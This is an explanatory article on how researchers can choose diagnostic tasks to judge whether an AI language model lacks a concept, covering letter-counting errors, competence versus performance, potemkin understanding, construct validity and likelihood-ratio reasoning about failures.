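# How to choose tasks that show whether an AI model lacks a concept

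## What a failed task can and cannot show

Researchers test AI models partly to learn which concepts the models have. They use diagnostic tasks, which are chosen so that passing or failing is evidence of whether a system has a particular concept. Psychologists have given such tasks to infants and animals for more than a century. They have long had the same difficulty interpreting failures, because a failure may mean that the concept is missing or only that something else prevented success.

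Letter counting is the best-known example for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In 2024 most of them answered 2 instead of 3 when asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", according to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024). One explanation is that the models never receive the letters. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes the model a number for each. "Strawberry" may be split into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the numbers for these tokens don't show the r's.

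### The "strawberry" error and current models

The error was good evidence that those models gave unreliable letter counts when asked in that way, but poor evidence that they lacked the concept of number or of a letter. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* describes a workaround in which the user asks the model to list the letters of the word in order, then asks how many r's the list contains. GPT-4 then correctly answered 3. One word is weak evidence, but a system that couldn't count should have failed this version too.

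Researchers do not agree that tokens caused the "strawberry" error. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) describes an experiment in which models received the tested word as single characters and did about as badly as before, or worse. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models of the GPT-4o generation on counting a given letter in a word. Correctness correlated only very weakly with the number of tokens (−0.05 on average), and more strongly with the word's length (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31). *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect of tokens when models had to give the length of a word. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the fairly small open models in the study were right on 97.7% of English words that formed a single token and 46.2% of words that took six or more. Long words take more tokens, so length may explain part of that drop. Tokens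 probably matter for some character tasks and much less for others.

Newer models do much better, though how much depends on how a tester runs them. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) asked six models five counting questions, 100 times each, with the reasoning setting off and then on high. With reasoning on, a model generates intermediate steps before its answer. Three of the questions used invented words such as "waspbewwy", which no model could have memorised. The table's last column gives the share of answers that spelled the word out letter by letter even with reasoning off.

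| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning high | Spelled the word out, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 96.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 counted the w's in "waspbewwy" correctly in none of 100 attempts with reasoning off and in all 100 with it on. A tester who ran only the first condition might have wrongly reported that GPT-5.4 cannot count letters in unfamiliar words. The two Claude models did not need reasoning turned on because they mostly wrote out the letters in their visible answers.

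Products still make counting mistakes. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video that circulated in September 2026, in which ChatGPT's voice mode counted three e's in "seventeen" and stuck to that answer after spelling the word aloud. Tokenization alone doesn't explain this well, because the model had just produced the letters one at a time.

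### Competence and performance

A concept here means a capacity to recognise something, such as a quantity or another person's belief, and apply it to new cases. Competence is the underlying capacity a task is meant to reveal, and performance is what the system does on the task under given conditions. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for grammar. A speaker who garbles a sentence because they are tired still knows the language.

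A model that has a concept can still fail a task because of auxiliary factors, meaning anything other than the concept under test that affects success, such as input format, memory, counting or answer length. What counts as auxiliary depends on the concept. If the task is to count letters in "strawberry", spelling is an auxiliary factor when the tester wants to know whether the model has the concept of number, but counting is the auxiliary factor when the tester wants to know whether it has learned spelling.

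A subject can fail a task despite having the capacity it is meant to test, or succeed without having it. The standard example of success without the capacity is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that appeared to do arithmetic, read clocks and recognise playing cards, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Observers suspected a trick by the trainer, but Hans performed just as well with the trainer away, and an official inquiry in 1904 declared his abilities genuine. By 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the solution or Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been stopping his taps in response to small, unintentional changes in the questioner's expression.

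A language model can also succeed for the wrong reason. By November 2025, leading models could give the right number of r's in "strawberry", but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that slight variations, such as a misspelling with an extra r, still produced errors. The paper suggests that developers had probably trained the models on the famous question.

Psychologists still dispute what it means when young infants fail to search for a hidden toy. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist, hid toys under a cloth while infants watched, and found that before about eight months they didn't try to uncover them. He concluded that young infants lack object permanence, the concept of an object that continues to exist out of sight. But fetching a toy from under a cloth also takes planning and coordinated movement. In *Object Permanence in Five-Month-Old Infants* (1985), Renée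 Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tried a test that required only looking. A screen swung backwards like a drawbridge towards a box, hiding it from view. The infants looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space the box occupied than when it stopped against the box. The experimenters took this as a sign that the infants expected the box to still be there.

Critics answered that infants may just like to watch the longer movement. In 1997, Yuko Munakata and colleagues taught seven-month-olds an action that would bring a toy within reach. The infants used it more often when the toy was behind a transparent screen than when an opaque one hid it. The action was the same in both conditions, so clumsiness alone could not explain the difference. Munakata's group proposed that the infants' knowledge of hidden objects was strong enough to guide looking but too weak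 to guide reaching. If that is right, whether an infant of that age has the concept may not be a yes-or-no question.

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same abilities, including analogical reasoning and judgements of grammar. Models scored lower on the more demanding versions, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A demanding test therefore understates the abilities of weak models more than those of strong ones, so a difference in how well models cope with the test can look like a difference in the ability itself.

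### The inference from failure to absence

Written out, the argument that a failure reveals a missing concept has three lines:

1. The model failed the task.
2. A system with the concept would have passed it.
3. Therefore the model lacks the concept.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The first premise usually looks safe, but it needs checking. In the "seventeen" video, the voice said its underlying model was GPT-6, but an OpenAI employee then explained that an older model, GPT-Live-1, had produced the answers. Anyone who had recorded that clip as a failure of GPT-6 would have gotten the first premise wrong.

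The argument depends mostly on line 2. Taken strictly, that line is nearly always false, because people who can count sometimes miscount. A defensible version says that a system with the concept would very probably have passed, though how probable is a quantitative question. Pfungst's test gave strong evidence that the horse could not add, because a horse that could add would not have failed when the questioner didn't know the sum. Failing "How many r's are in strawberry?" is much weaker evidence of a missing concept, because a system could have the concepts of letter and number and still lack access to the spelling.

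In *Deflating Deflationism*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine a more cautious form of the argument, which they call the robustness strategy. It assumes that a model with some capability should perform robustly on every type of task for which that capability is enough. If the model fails one such task, the capability is no longer the best explanation of its successes elsewhere, and we should be less confident that the model has it. This is an inference to the best explanation, which accepts a hypothesis because it explains the facts better than its rivals do. For example, if a student does well on a tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, the tutor may suspect that the student has memorised the questions.

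Grzankowski and colleagues add that a failure is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if no equally good explanation of the failure allows that the model has it. They think the "strawberry" failure has such an explanation, because a model that receives tokens has no direct access to letters, which makes the failure more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. The evidence that tokens cause the failure is more mixed than they allow, but their point still holds, because GPT-5.4's results with reasoning on rule out a missing concept, whatever the cause.

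Another explanation for a failure should count only if it accounts for the failure as well as a missing concept does. Otherwise, a determined defender could excuse any failure, and no result would ever count against a model. The surest way to support another explanation is to test a prediction that the missing-concept explanation does not make. For example, suppose a model miscounts the letters in a word. If poor access to letters caused the error, writing the letters out should help, but if the model cannot count, writing them out should make no difference.

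*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes models that seemed not to grasp that a relation runs both ways. Models that had learned in training that A is B often could not answer that B is A. For instance, they could name a celebrity's parent but could not name the celebrity when given the parent. But when a prompt supplied the facts, the same kind of model reversed them without difficulty, so the fault lies in how training stores facts. An excuse for a failure is a weaker explanation if it doesn't predict when the model will succeed, as this one does. Grzankowski and colleagues themselves accept that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors can be strong evidence that a model lacks a concept.

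### Why researchers disagree about failures on easy tasks

Some researchers think failures on easy tasks are especially informative. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that if a model cannot reliably do something as elementary as counting letters, its success on harder problems may rest on unstable foundations. Mitchell similarly worries that high scores can come from memorised answers or accidental regularities in a test, which simple variations help to expose. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave GPT models letter puzzles that used a reordered alphabet. People solved them about as well as the originals, while the models did substantially worse. Failure on an easy variant is also harder to attribute to difficulty, at least by human standards, because anyone who understands the original puzzle should be able to solve the variant.

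Other researchers distrust that last step, because a task that is easy for a person may not be easy for a model. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) call it "auxiliary oversight" to assume that a failure always means the competence is missing. There may also be a double standard. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against expecting near-perfect scores from models while dismissing human mistakes as slips.

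Grzankowski and colleagues compare a mistake that models make on a reworded riddle with one that people make about Noah's Ark. In the original riddle, a boy's father dies in a crash, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given that answer even when the riddle was rewritten so that the mother had died. Similarly, many people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that they cannot reason. The comparison is suggestive, but it would be stronger if people got the rewritten riddle wrong as readily as models did.

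The models that Datta and colleagues tested, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, picked the right letter count from three options little more often than chance. Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal states could recover the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models encode the answer and then suppress it. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, urge caution about such conclusions, because a model may store facts about a word's letters along with the word, whether or not anyone has asked about them. A researcher may therefore be able to extract information that the model has not used.

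The underlying disagreement is about line 2 of the inference. Some people take failures on simple cases seriously because they think a real grasp of a concept would carry over to those cases, but others distrust such failures because they think nobody knows which cases are simple for a model until they check.

### What depends on the answer

Forecasts depend on why a model failed. If it lacks a concept, the failure may last until someone finds a new way to train or build models. If an auxiliary factor caused the failure, the next release or a change of setting can remove it. GPT-5.4-mini went from 32.6% to 96.0% on letter counting with no new training. A forecaster who treated the first figure as a measure of missing ability would have predicted slow progress, even though changing a setting had already mostly solved the problem.

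In safety work, reading too much or too little into a failure can do harm. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to break into a test computer and the model fails. If the cause was a badly written prompt or a missing software tool, the evaluator may declare the model safe even though a better-equipped user could use it in an attack. An evaluator might also dismiss a real gap as a flaw in the test, then put the model in charge of work that needs the missing concept.

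The broadest claims are about whole methods. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Yann LeCun holds that language models which generate text one token at a time lack a model of the world in principle, and he has proposed a different design for that reason. Failures by particular models are not enough to support such a claim, because models that use the same method can be trained differently. The textbook gives an example from the board game Othello. A model trained on the games of human champions failed tests of whether it had a coherent picture of the game, while a model trained on randomly generated games passed them. If researchers had tested only the first model, its failure would have looked like a limit of the method, when the cause was probably the narrow range of positions that champions play.

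## Deciding what having the concept would mean

The claim that a model lacks the concept of inside and outside could mean several things. The model may be unable to tell whether a dot lies within a closed curve. It may be unable to work out that a coin is in a drawer when the coin is in a box and the box is in the drawer. Or it may do both correctly, but by a method that no person would use and that the tester thinks doesn't count. A tester who concludes from a failed task that the model lacks the concept is assuming that a system with the concept would very probably have passed. Nobody can judge that assumption without knowing what having the concept involves.

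The tester should define what having the concept would mean before choosing any tasks, because it is easy to fit a definition to the results. A sceptic can dismiss success at sorting drawings by saying that real understanding would extend to phrases such as "inside job", and a defender can excuse failure by saying that drawings were never the point. A written definition also determines which demands of a task are auxiliary factors. For example, good eyesight is auxiliary if the concept is supposed to apply to stories as well as pictures.

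### Standards for having a concept

The simplest standard is success across a stated range of cases. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a consistent pattern in a model's behaviour over groups of similar test items, which it calls capability slices. By this definition, one failed item is not enough for a diagnosis, because ambiguous wording, unstable text generation or a program that misread the answer may have caused the failure. To test the concept of inside and outside, one slice might consist of dots in circles and another of dots in winding shapes. A model that gets nearly all the circles right but does no better than guessing on the winding shapes has a consistent weakness, though the tester still has to find its cause. The drawback of this standard is that a model could succeed throughout the stated range with a method that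 fails just beyond it.

A stricter standard is systematic recombination, the ability to reuse the parts of one thought in another. People who understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based an argument against neural networks on this observation. A symbolic system stores the relation and the three names separately and can easily rearrange them, but a neural network need not store them that way, so its success with one sentence does not guarantee success with the other. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for an explanation of why such abilities come together, and that a network could pass every behavioural test without supplying one. A tester can still use the behavioural standard, by which a model that can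 interpret "the cup is in the box" should also be able to interpret "the box is in the cup".

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that they had trained a network that met the challenge. The network saw strings of invented words paired with rows of coloured discs, and had to translate a new string into discs. Some words named a colour, and others named an operation, such as repeating the previous colour three times. One colour word appeared only on its own in the examples, so the network had to combine it with an operation for the first time in the test.

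Goodale and Mascarenhas retested the best-performing version on 100 randomly generated strings, trying each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was right under all assignments for 51 strings, under only some for 24 and under none for 25. It could handle one string but failed more than half the time on another that differed by a single colour word. Its accuracy on the second string was 62% when the new colour was green and 16% when it was yellow. If the network treated colour words as interchangeable, the two accuracies should be the same.

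Another of Goodale and Mascarenhas's results is harder to interpret. In training, every operation had produced between two and eight discs. The network could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or to "repeat" it just once, and limited memory cannot explain the second failure. It also failed when the answer was among the examples and it only had to copy it. They regard this copying failure as perhaps the most damaging result. But a network that cannot copy nine discs will fail to repeat a colour nine times even if it has grasped repetition, so the copying failure weakens the repetition result as evidence about that concept. The 100 strings are better evidence of unsystematic behaviour. Nobody has given the new strings to people, though Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better.

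A tester could go further and require the model to use the concept as humans do. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf object to one version of this demand, "mechanistic chauvinism", which treats any substantial difference between a model's method and the human method as a sign that the model lacks real competence, however well it performs. They would credit a model with competence at addition if it had learned a general procedure different from the one people use, because the procedure works for new sums. A giant table of memorised sums would not qualify, because it is useless for any sum it does not contain. They accept that researchers must start from human abilities, but only as a guide to what to look for. If the definition of an ability included how brains implement it, no computer could have the ability, so testing for it would be pointless.

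Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that people interpret words such as "reasoning" in the same way for a model as for a person. They expect the behaviour to generalise broadly and related abilities to come with it. This is a good reason to require a human-like concept. Someone who hears that a warehouse robot understands "inside" will assume it knows that moving a crate also moves the crate's contents. If the robot can only sort pictures of dots and circles, the description will have misled them.

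The objection and the reply are compatible. To predict a system, people need it to succeed and fail roughly where they expect, whether or not it computes as a brain does. So a tester can reasonably require human-like generalisation without requiring a human-like method. A system that uses an unfamiliar method may well fail where people don't expect, which is a reason to test it more widely.

Another standard comes from philosophers, who have long suggested that a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried. Applied to models, this separates being unable to do a task from not attempting it. "Trying" here means only that aiming at the task is the best explanation of the model's output. A tester can check this by changing the question. If a model is judging whether a dot is inside a curve, moving the dot across the curve should change its answer, but recolouring the curve should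 not. A model that answers "inside" to everything fails this check, so even its correct answers are no evidence that it has the concept. The tester discards outputs that fail the check and counts successes among the rest. The model has the ability if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of conditions, such as a particular prompt or reasoning setting.

This conditional standard makes it hard to show that a model lacks a concept, because success under one favourable set of conditions refutes the claim. GPT-5.4, for example, counts as able to count letters because it did so reliably with reasoning on. The standard can also leave a tester with no answers to score. A model without the concept may not respond to the relevant changes at all, and the tester would then discard its answers on the grounds that it wasn't trying. Testers should therefore report how many answers they discarded.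 If the model received clear instructions and follows them on similar tasks, a high number of discarded answers is evidence that it lacks the concept.

The most usable standard for claiming that a model lacks a concept combines parts of these standards. The tester specifies a range of cases, includes new combinations of familiar parts, and gives the model a fair chance under several conditions. The tester doesn't need to determine how the model arrives at its answers.

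### Potemkin understanding

An exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few questions can be enough to test people but may not be enough to test models. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the three lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in every haiku. Suppose the only other human misunderstanding is that any three-line poem is a haiku. An examiner could then catch both by asking whether one 5-8-5 poem is a haiku. But a model might have learned that a haiku is any poem that mentions a frog. If the examiner's poem doesn't mention one, the model correctly answers no and passes.

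Formally, $X$ is the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function $f: X \to \{0,1\}$ that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $F_h$ is the set of interpretations that people could have. A keystone set $S \subseteq X$ is a minimal set of strings such that, for any $f$ in $F_h$, if $f(x) = f^*(x)$ for every $x$ in $S$, then $f = f^*$. A person who gets every question in the set right must therefore have understood the concept, and removing any question would break this guarantee.

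A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation $f$ matches $f^*$ on a whole keystone set but differs from it on other strings. Each string that the model gets wrong is a potemkin. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. A keystone set is a valid test for models when $F_l$, the set of interpretations that language models could have, equals $F_h$, the set that people could have. It is enough for $F_l$ to lie within $F_h$, because models can then misunderstand a concept only in ways that people can.

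To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques such as slant rhyme, nine came from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, and eleven were psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined every concept, and the researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves. They treated a correct definition as the keystone, on the grounds that a person who can clearly define a haiku has understood what one is. The models then had to use the concepts in three tasks:

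- **Classification:** The model judged whether an example was a true instance of the concept. The examples included poems, games devised by economics PhD students, and Reddit posts in which psychologists had looked for biases.
- **Generation:** The model produced an instance that met extra constraints, such as using dialogue and including the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** The model changed an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept.

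The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate is the share of a model's answers that are wrong when it has defined the concept correctly. In classification, where guessing is right half the time, the researchers doubled this share so that a rate of 1 means the model did no better than chance. The table gives both the reported rates and the plain share of wrong answers.

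| Task | Answers collected | Overall potemkin rate | Wrong answers | Lowest and highest rate for a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 2,030 | 0.55 | about 28% | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1), 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generation | 224 | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23 (Claude 3.5), 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Editing | 791 | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29 (Claude 3.5), 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

These errors could come from a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept, or from conflicting ideas within the same model. To find out which, the researchers asked nine models to produce true and false instances of each concept, then asked each model in a separate query to classify its own instances. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini less than 2%.

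A second procedure extends this self-checking to other subjects. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. If it is right, it writes five new questions on the same concept, answers them, and writes a subtly wrong version of each answer. The same model then grades the answers, and the researchers count a potemkin whenever it rejects one of its original answers or accepts an altered one. When the model rejects its own answer, it misunderstood something either when it answered or when it graded. The method misses cases in which the model accepts its own wrong answer, so Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound. The overall rate was 0.62, again doubled, so about 31% of the grades were not the expected ones.

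The study's doubled figures make the errors look larger to a reader who misses the scaling. This is a fault of presentation, and it does not affect the rates for generation or editing, which at least one critic mistakenly halved too. Critics' more serious worry is that a definition is a poor keystone. Students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, so people can show the same gap. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipate this with a simulation that required models to classify several examples correctly as well as give the definition. Models that did both were only modestly better on ten further questions. This suggests that a longer keystone would not have removed the problem for models, but it does not show that a definition is enough for people.

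The most damaging gap is that the researchers never gave the tasks to people. They offer only selected examples of mistakes that they judge a person who understood the concept would not make. Some of the tasks look hard for anyone. For example, one game theory prompt asks for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, and may also forbid repeating a number. Many people who understand Pareto optimality would probably get this wrong at the first attempt. Averaged over the seven models, the error rate for generation was about 71% in game theory and 16% for psychological biases, so the difficulty of meeting several constraints at once may explain much of the overall figure. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 edited answers.

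The labels for the Reddit posts are also uncertain. Three psychologists judged whether the writer of each post showed a given bias, and the majority view became the label, so a model that agreed with a dissenting psychologist counted as wrong. Claude 3.5 made no errors when it generated or edited examples of biases, yet it disagreed with the labels on about 31% of the posts. Unclear posts would explain this pattern better than a missing concept would.

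The definition of potemkin understanding also doesn't allow for slips. A single wrong answer means that $f \neq f^*$, so a person who once misjudged a haiku in a hurry would also lack the correct interpretation. For the same reason, the lower bound is on errors and inconsistencies of every kind, including those from careless grading and badly written questions, not on missing concepts.

These criticisms weaken the study's rates more than its framework. They don't address the argument that an exam may work for people because it catches human misunderstandings, yet miss a model's. The study also shows that, for the models it tested, a correct definition was poor evidence that the model could use the concept. GPT-4o's self-contradictions support this finding without relying on anyone's labels. The study does not establish that no person would make such a combination of errors, or that the models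 lacked the concepts they misapplied. The models are also several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

If a model passes a keystone set, a tester can infer that it understands the concept. But to infer from failure that the concept is missing, the tester needs questions that a system with the concept would almost never get wrong, and a good keystone question may not be one of them.

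### Construct validity

Psychologists call a capacity they cannot observe directly, such as reasoning, a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its designers claim to measure. Rival accounts of what this takes lead to different advice on how to support a claim about a model.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of expected relations between the construct, other constructs and test results. Researchers can then assess a test's validity by checking whether its scores relate to other scores as expected. For instance, a widely used theory of human intelligence links reasoning to working memory and processing speed, and places narrower tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, under reasoning. A test that contained only number sequences would cover too little of reasoning,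 however good its questions were.

Freiesleben defends this account for language models and recommends that researchers draw up the network before they build a benchmark (a standard set of test questions with a scoring rule). One main rival is Denny Borsboom's causal account, which holds that a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks no one can currently show this for models. Researchers have traced some narrow behaviours, such as recalling a location or adding numbers, to parts of a model, but they have not done this for broad capacities such as reasoning.

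Borsboom has objected that relations of this kind define few, if any, psychological terms unambiguously. Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks are sparse partly because psychologists cannot easily give the same people dozens of tests, whereas a researcher can test the same model as often as they like. But more tests help only if their results can be used to distinguish constructs. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that statistical methods for extracting capabilities from many benchmark scores often measure model size instead. Large models tend to do better at almost everything. If scores for "inside and outside" rise together with scores for reading maps, the two abilities may be related, or both may just improve with size. Comparing models of similar size would be more informative.

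We also don't know whether a network drawn from human psychology fits a model at all. Freiesleben would start from the human network, because people will interpret the words in the human way, and revise it where models turn out to differ. If a claim that a model lacks a concept relies on a prediction such as "a system with this concept can also do that", the prediction is therefore an assumption to check, since it may not hold for all systems.

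In the inferential account, which Samuel Messick proposed in 1989 and Michael Kane later refined, validity is a property of a particular conclusion drawn from a test's scores, not of the test itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) apply this account to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They write the argument as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models, $A$ the extra assumptions and $I$ the conclusion. In this approach, researchers first state the conclusion they want to draw and list the assumptions it needs. They then gather evidence for and against each assumption and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

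In the Fragile Families Challenge, many research teams tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and all of them did poorly. Some researchers wondered whether life outcomes are unpredictable in principle. Freiesleben and Zezulka answer that the poor scores would support this only with evidence against other explanations, such as too few participants or missing information about important parts of the participants' lives. Similarly, a model's failure on a task supports the conclusion that it lacks a concept only with evidence against other explanations for the failure.

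Freiesleben criticises the inferential account for offering little help with what a construct is, which is the harder question for concepts such as reasoning. But Kane accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network, so the two accounts work well together. The network gives the claim its content by specifying what else should be true of a system that has the concept. A tester can then use the inferential method to list the assumptions needed to get from a particular failure to that claim.

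Designers of benchmarks often skip the first of these jobs. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started from 46,114 articles in the proceedings of six leading conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened these down to 522. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered a set of questions about each. They found that:

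- 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested.
- 61.2% treated what they measured as a combination of several abilities.
- 53.4% gave evidence for the benchmark's construct validity.
- 32.4% included a comparison with human performance.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A second expert reviewed 46 of the articles and agreed only moderately with the first (a score of 0.524, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement), so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Still, roughly a fifth of the articles give no definition, which makes it hard to interpret a failure as a missing concept.

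Bean and colleagues recommend that designers define precisely what they want to measure, state what they leave out, and measure any components separately. When a definition is disputed, they suggest saying what does not count, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.

### A written specification for "inside and outside"

Suppose the tester begins with the claim "the model doesn't understand inside and outside". This is one of the concepts that the puzzle set ConceptARC uses to group its items, and it seems simple enough for most people to agree on clear cases. But drawings of containers require the model to process an image, while descriptions require it to follow a text, so the tester should treat them as two components and score them separately.

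In a drawing, a point is inside a curve if every path from the point to the edge of the picture crosses the curve. This definition settles some cases that ordinary usage leaves vague. For example, nothing is inside a curve with a gap, because a path can pass through the gap. Drawings with gaps are worth including because they test whether the model distinguishes being enclosed from being roughly in the middle of something. For containers, the tester can rely on ordinary usage and exclude cases on which people disagree, such as a spoon that sticks out of a cup.

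| Part of the specification | Drawings | Containers in a text |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "inside" | Every path to the edge of the picture crosses the curve | The object is within the space that the container surrounds |
| Included cases | Curves of any shape, size or colour; curves within curves; curves with a gap | Up to three containers, one inside another; containers that someone moves; pairs with reversed roles, such as a cup in a box and a box in a cup |
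| Excluded cases | Points on the line; drawings that careful adults often misjudge | Objects partly in a container; figurative phrases such as "inside job" |
| Does not count as having the concept | Answering "inside" whenever the point is near the centre | Repeating the last container that the text mentions |
| Predicted links | Knowing where spilled paint could spread without crossing a line | Knowing that a coin leaves the room when someone carries out the box that holds it |

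The predicted links between abilities form a small nomological network. Locating dots and predicting where paint would spread depend on the same enclosed regions. If a model fails at the first but reliably does the second, the tester should suspect the wording of the dot questions before concluding that the model lacks the concept. The network also includes abilities that should have little to do with the concept, such as naming colours. If a model's answers change when the tester recolours a curve, its correct answers may depend on something other than the concept.

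Under this specification, any method counts if it works across the included cases. The model doesn't have to trace paths or imagine boxes as a person would. The limit of three containers keeps the results from depending mainly on memory. A tester could also justify a limit of four if they set it before seeing any answers.

With the specification written, the tester can replace the original claim with a narrower one: "Across the included drawings and texts, the model does not reliably distinguish what is inside from what is outside." The results support this claim only if the model fails with both drawings and texts. If it fails only with drawings, it may have the concept but be unable to apply it to images, and poor vision would be the first explanation to check.

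## Choosing tasks that a system with the concept would pass

Suppose a model says that a dot is outside a curve when it is inside. If the curve is a plain circle, the mistake is strong evidence that the model lacks the concept, because almost any system with the concept would answer correctly. The same mistake is only weak evidence if the curve winds like a maze and careful adults also get it wrong. Testers can quantify this difference and use it to choose tasks.

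### How much one failure should change the estimate

The number is a likelihood ratio, which compares how often systems without the concept would fail a task with how often systems that have it would fail:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{lacks concept})}{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{has concept})}$$

By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the tester gets the odds that a model lacks the concept after a failure by multiplying the odds before the test by a ratio. The ratio is the probability that a system without the concept would fail, divided by the probability that a system with it would fail. For example, a task might show a closed curve and twenty labelled dots and ask the model to name the only dot inside the curve. A system without the concept would have to guess, so it would fail 95% of the time. If a system with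 the concept would fail 10% of the time, the ratio is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. If the tester began undecided, with odds of 1 to 1, the odds after a failure are 9.5 to 1 that the concept is missing, a probability of about 0.90.

Now suppose the picture is so small that the line is hard to see, and systems with the concept fail 60% of the time. The ratio drops to about 1.58, and a failure raises the probability only to about 0.61, so the tester learns very little from the same wrong answer.

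| Task | Fails without the concept | Fails with the concept | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the concept is missing after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture, one dot in twenty | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 0.90 |
| Clear picture, yes-or-no question | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.83 |
| Tiny picture, one dot in twenty | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 0.61 |

A yes-or-no question is a weaker test than the choice among twenty dots because a system without the concept passes half the time by luck. How much a failure shows also depends on the starting odds. If the odds from earlier results were 9 to 1 that the model has the concept, a failure on the best task in the table would raise the probability that it lacks the concept to only about 0.51.

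Passing the task with the tiny picture would still be informative, because a system with the concept passes 40% of the time and a system without it passes 5% of the time. A pass therefore makes the odds 8 to 1 that the model has the concept. A hard task can be a good way to show that a model has a concept even if it is a poor way to show that the model lacks it.

In practice, it is hard to estimate how often a system with the concept would fail the task. Testers can measure how often people fail, or how often other models fail after showing the concept elsewhere, but neither group is a perfect stand-in for the model under test. If a system with the concept would rarely fail, the task comes close to what philosophers call a severe test of the claim that the model lacks the concept, meaning a test that would very probably have gone against the claim if it were false.

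### Ten failures with one cause

Failures by one model on one kind of item are rarely independent. If they were, a tester who saw a model fail ten tiny pictures could multiply the odds by 1.58 ten times, bringing them to about 99 to 1, a probability of 0.99.

Suppose the 60% failure rate has one main cause, which is that five in nine systems with the concept cannot make out thin lines and so fail every tiny picture. The other four in nine see the lines well and fail 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is still 5/9 + (4/9 × 0.10) = 0.60, but a system with the concept now has about a 56% chance of failing all ten pictures. Even if a system without the concept were certain to fail all ten, the ratio would be only 1/0.56, or 1.8, and the nine extra failures would raise the probability of absence only from 0.61 to 0.64.

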